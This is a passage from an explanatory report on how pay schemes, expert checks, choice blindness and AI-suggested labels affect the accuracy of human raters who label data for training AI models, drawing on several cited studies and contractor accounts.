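More care eliminates random guesses but doesn't change what careful raters believe, so it more than doubles the leads of both the right and wrong answers. Collecting more votes doesn't help with the second item, because the result only settles more firmly around 60%.

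The model assumes that p stays fixed when raters become more careful. In practice, a more careful rater may look up a source and find the mistake, which would lower the 60%. But if raters can't check the answer, paying them to be careful only gives the employer a more precise measurement of what raters find convincing.

Evidence from reward models suggests that which labels are wrong matters as much as how many. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) reversed a random 10% of the human preferences in a training set, which lowered one reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing 30% nearly destroyed the signal when the reversed labels came from the closest pairs, but left it largely intact when they came from the clearest. If persuasion mainly sways raters on close calls, the resulting errors could do much more damage than the same number of random errors.

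### Measuring care

An employer can't observe η directly. One option is to have an expert judge some of the same items. If the expert prefers A with probability p_e, the chance that the rater and the expert agree is

(1 + cη)/2, where c = 4(p − ½)(p_e − ½).

When both p and p_e are 0.8, a rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 68% of the time, and one who is careful half the time agrees 59% of the time. In a sample of 50 items, chance can easily move a rater's score by seven points, so the employer could mistake one for the other. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that for three of their four datasets, an employer would need to check between 100 and 500 items per rater. An employer who could afford that many checks might as well have the experts do the rating.

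The expert may also recognize the flaw in an argument that persuades most raters. If only 40% of careful raters choose the right answer and the expert chooses it 90% of the time, a careful rater agrees with the expert 42% of the time, while a rater who flips a coin agrees 50% of the time. The expert's answers would reveal the shared mistake, but an employer who took low agreement as a sign of laziness would wrongly blame the careful raters.

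Liu, Wang and colleagues suggest showing raters some items twice and paying a bonus if they give the same verdict often enough. A careful rater might repeat 95% of verdicts, compared with 50% for someone who flips a coin, so this method needs far fewer items to measure care. It can't measure correctness, because a rater who is persuaded by the same wrong answer twice still passes. So would the contractor who told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst output on purpose.

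### When agreement earns the money

Employers could also pay raters for agreeing with one another, which requires no reference answer. Suppose a wrong answer persuades 60% of raters, and each rater earns $1 for giving the same verdict as a randomly chosen colleague. A rater who has spotted the mistake earns an average of 60 cents by endorsing the answer, but only 40 cents by honestly rejecting it.

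Honesty costs a rater more when the pay depends on agreeing with a majority. The majority of five randomly chosen colleagues will endorse the wrong answer 68% of the time and reject it 32% of the time, so rejecting it costs the rater about 37 cents. Honesty also costs more when colleagues are more careful. In the original scheme, if colleagues flip a coin on half the items, they endorse the wrong answer only 55% of the time, and rejecting it costs 10 cents instead of 20.

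Paying raters for agreeing with a colleague works well when most raters are right. If the wrong answer persuades only 30% of raters, a rater who rejects it will match a colleague 70% of the time. Raters who know the right answer also have a reason to give the wrong one only if they guess that their colleagues believe it. But raters who see the flaw in an argument can often see why others would find it convincing.

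It is not public whether any large developer pays such a bonus. Even without one, agreement can influence raters if it determines who gets work. When OpenAI screened raters for InstructGPT, it favored candidates who agreed with its researchers, and a reviewer who rejects unusual verdicts would have a similar effect.

### Preferences that people don't recognise

Some employers ask raters to explain their choices, which might discourage careless verdicts. Wu tested how well people recognise their own choices when they have to explain them. The 50 participants came from Prolific, which also supplied Hackenburg and colleagues' survey participants. They spoke fluent English, and earlier employers on the platform had accepted at least 95% of their work. Wu paid them more than Prolific's minimum rate and reports no bonus for accuracy. They were experienced online participants doing a rater's task,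 but not necessarily professional raters.

Each participant read 20 pairs of AI responses and chose the better one in each pair. Participants then sometimes saw their chosen response on a new page and were asked to explain the choice. For four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the rejected response instead, under a heading that labeled it as the participant's selection. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps, an effect psychologists call choice blindness, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

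One question was why people call Lucifer the "morning star". A participant chose a response that explained the link with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other response for its "specific and accurate information", although it called Lucifer a planet.

The 91% figure probably overstates how often people missed the swaps. Wu counted a swap as noticed only if the written explanation mentioned it, but 40% of participants showed some awareness during the study or in a questionnaire afterwards. Many pairs may also have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's original labels only 56% of the time. The swap came after the vote, so in real rating work the original choice would already be on record.

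The experiment casts doubt on written explanations as a check. People's reasons for choices they had not made were as long as the reasons for their actual choices and took about as much time, so a reviewer could not have told them apart by length or time. The experiment didn't test persuasion by an argument, and it can't show whether accuracy pay or professional experience would help.

### Labels that follow an AI's suggestions

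Raters who see an AI's suggested answer first may adopt it even if it comes with no argument. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 Prolific workers paid $12 an hour. All were native English speakers who had attended college and had approval ratings of at least 95%. They had to spend at least three minutes reading the label definitions before they started.

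The main experiment used 200 excerpts from community conversations about the pandemic in New York. Five people read each excerpt and chose among 20 labels, such as mistrust of vaccines or the influence of family and friends. Some worked alone, while others also saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
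| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's score when people's majority labels count as correct (0 to 1) | 0.47 | 0.79 |

The suggestions had this effect even when the page said they came from an AI. They also changed what the labels seemed to show about the community. Without suggestions, a majority found four excerpts in which someone based a vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 when people saw GPT-4's labels as text. People who saw suggestions were no faster but felt more confident.

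The suggestions did not necessarily make the labels worse. The task was subjective, and GPT-4 may have pointed out themes that people had missed. The instructions also allowed people to use the suggestions. But GPT-4's higher score is clearly misleading, because the people whose labels were used to test it had already seen its answers. If an employer used those labels as reference answers, an accuracy bonus would partly reward raters for agreeing with GPT-4.

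Hidden test items did not reveal the influence of AI suggestions. Schroeder and colleagues gave each person two of these items, chosen because at least 13 of 15 people had agreed on the label in an earlier trial. People failed 11.6% of the tests, and AI suggestions did not significantly change that rate. Such easy items can catch someone who isn't reading, but they provide little evidence of how a rater labels items when the AI's opinion might change their answer.

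OpenAI's contractors ban the use of AI, which should prevent this kind of influence if raters obey. One contractor told Cox that people use AI "all the time" anyway. Raters who use it secretly may add a model's opinion to verdicts that the developer believes are human.

### Survey participants and professional raters compared

The two groups also share some weaknesses. In a course for survey researchers (*AAPOR short course 2026*), Eckman (2026) notes that the previous item can influence how people rate the next one, and that quality falls as they tire. Both problems may be worse for professional raters, because they judge many more items than someone taking a nine-minute survey.

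In the table below, documentation is strong if it comes from a developer's own account, moderate if it comes from worker surveys or documents that reporters have seen, and weak if it relies mostly on inference.

| Condition | Survey participants | Professional raters | Documentation for raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy pay | Usually a flat fee, with bonuses in some experiments | Mostly hourly pay. Bonuses for correct verdicts appear mainly in research studies | Moderate for hourly pay, weak for bonuses |
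| Agreement pay | Rare | No well-documented bonus, but agreement can affect who gets work | Strong for InstructGPT's screening, weak for current practice |
| Feedback | Usually none, or only at the end | Reviewers comment on some work, but may not explain why they suspect AI use | Moderate that reviews happen, weak on how much raters learn |
| Training | Brief instructions, sometimes with practice | Ranges from tests and detailed guidelines to a short introduction. Many workers call it inadequate | Moderate |
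| Expertise | Mostly the general public | Ranges from generalists to people with doctorates | Moderate that developers hire specialists, weak on whether they judge their own subjects |
| Time limits | Often none, but some experiments allow only minutes per item | Targets of 15 minutes for some tasks, and as little as three minutes in 2023 | Moderate |
| Access to sources | Varies. Some experiments allow web searches and others ban them | Some jobs include fact-checking, though deadlines limit it. Some projects ban AI tools | Moderate |
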